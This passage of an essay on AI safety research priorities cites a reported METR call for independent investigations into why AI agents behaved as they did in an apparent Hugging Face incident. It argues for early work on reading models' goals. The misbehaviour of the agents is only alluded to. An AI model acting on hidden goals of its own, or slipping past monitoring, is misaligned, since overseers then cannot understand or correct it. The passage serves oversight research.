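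Some research is valuable whether or not dangerous AI must pursue goals of its own. METR wants companies to investigate serious incidents by asking what motives drove the agents and how training produced those motives. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, outside researchers would rerun the models, search the training data for similar behaviour, and perhaps remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. These experiments could reveal a final goal, an instrumental goal or a habit learned from badly designed tasks.

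The kinds of safety work also differ in how long they take. A company can add a filter or close a gap in its monitoring within months, but nobody knows how long it will take to develop a reliable way to read a model's goals. A planner who thinks self-chosen goals are the only real danger needs such a method, and has good reason to start work on it before those goals appear because that work's finishing date is the hardest to predict.
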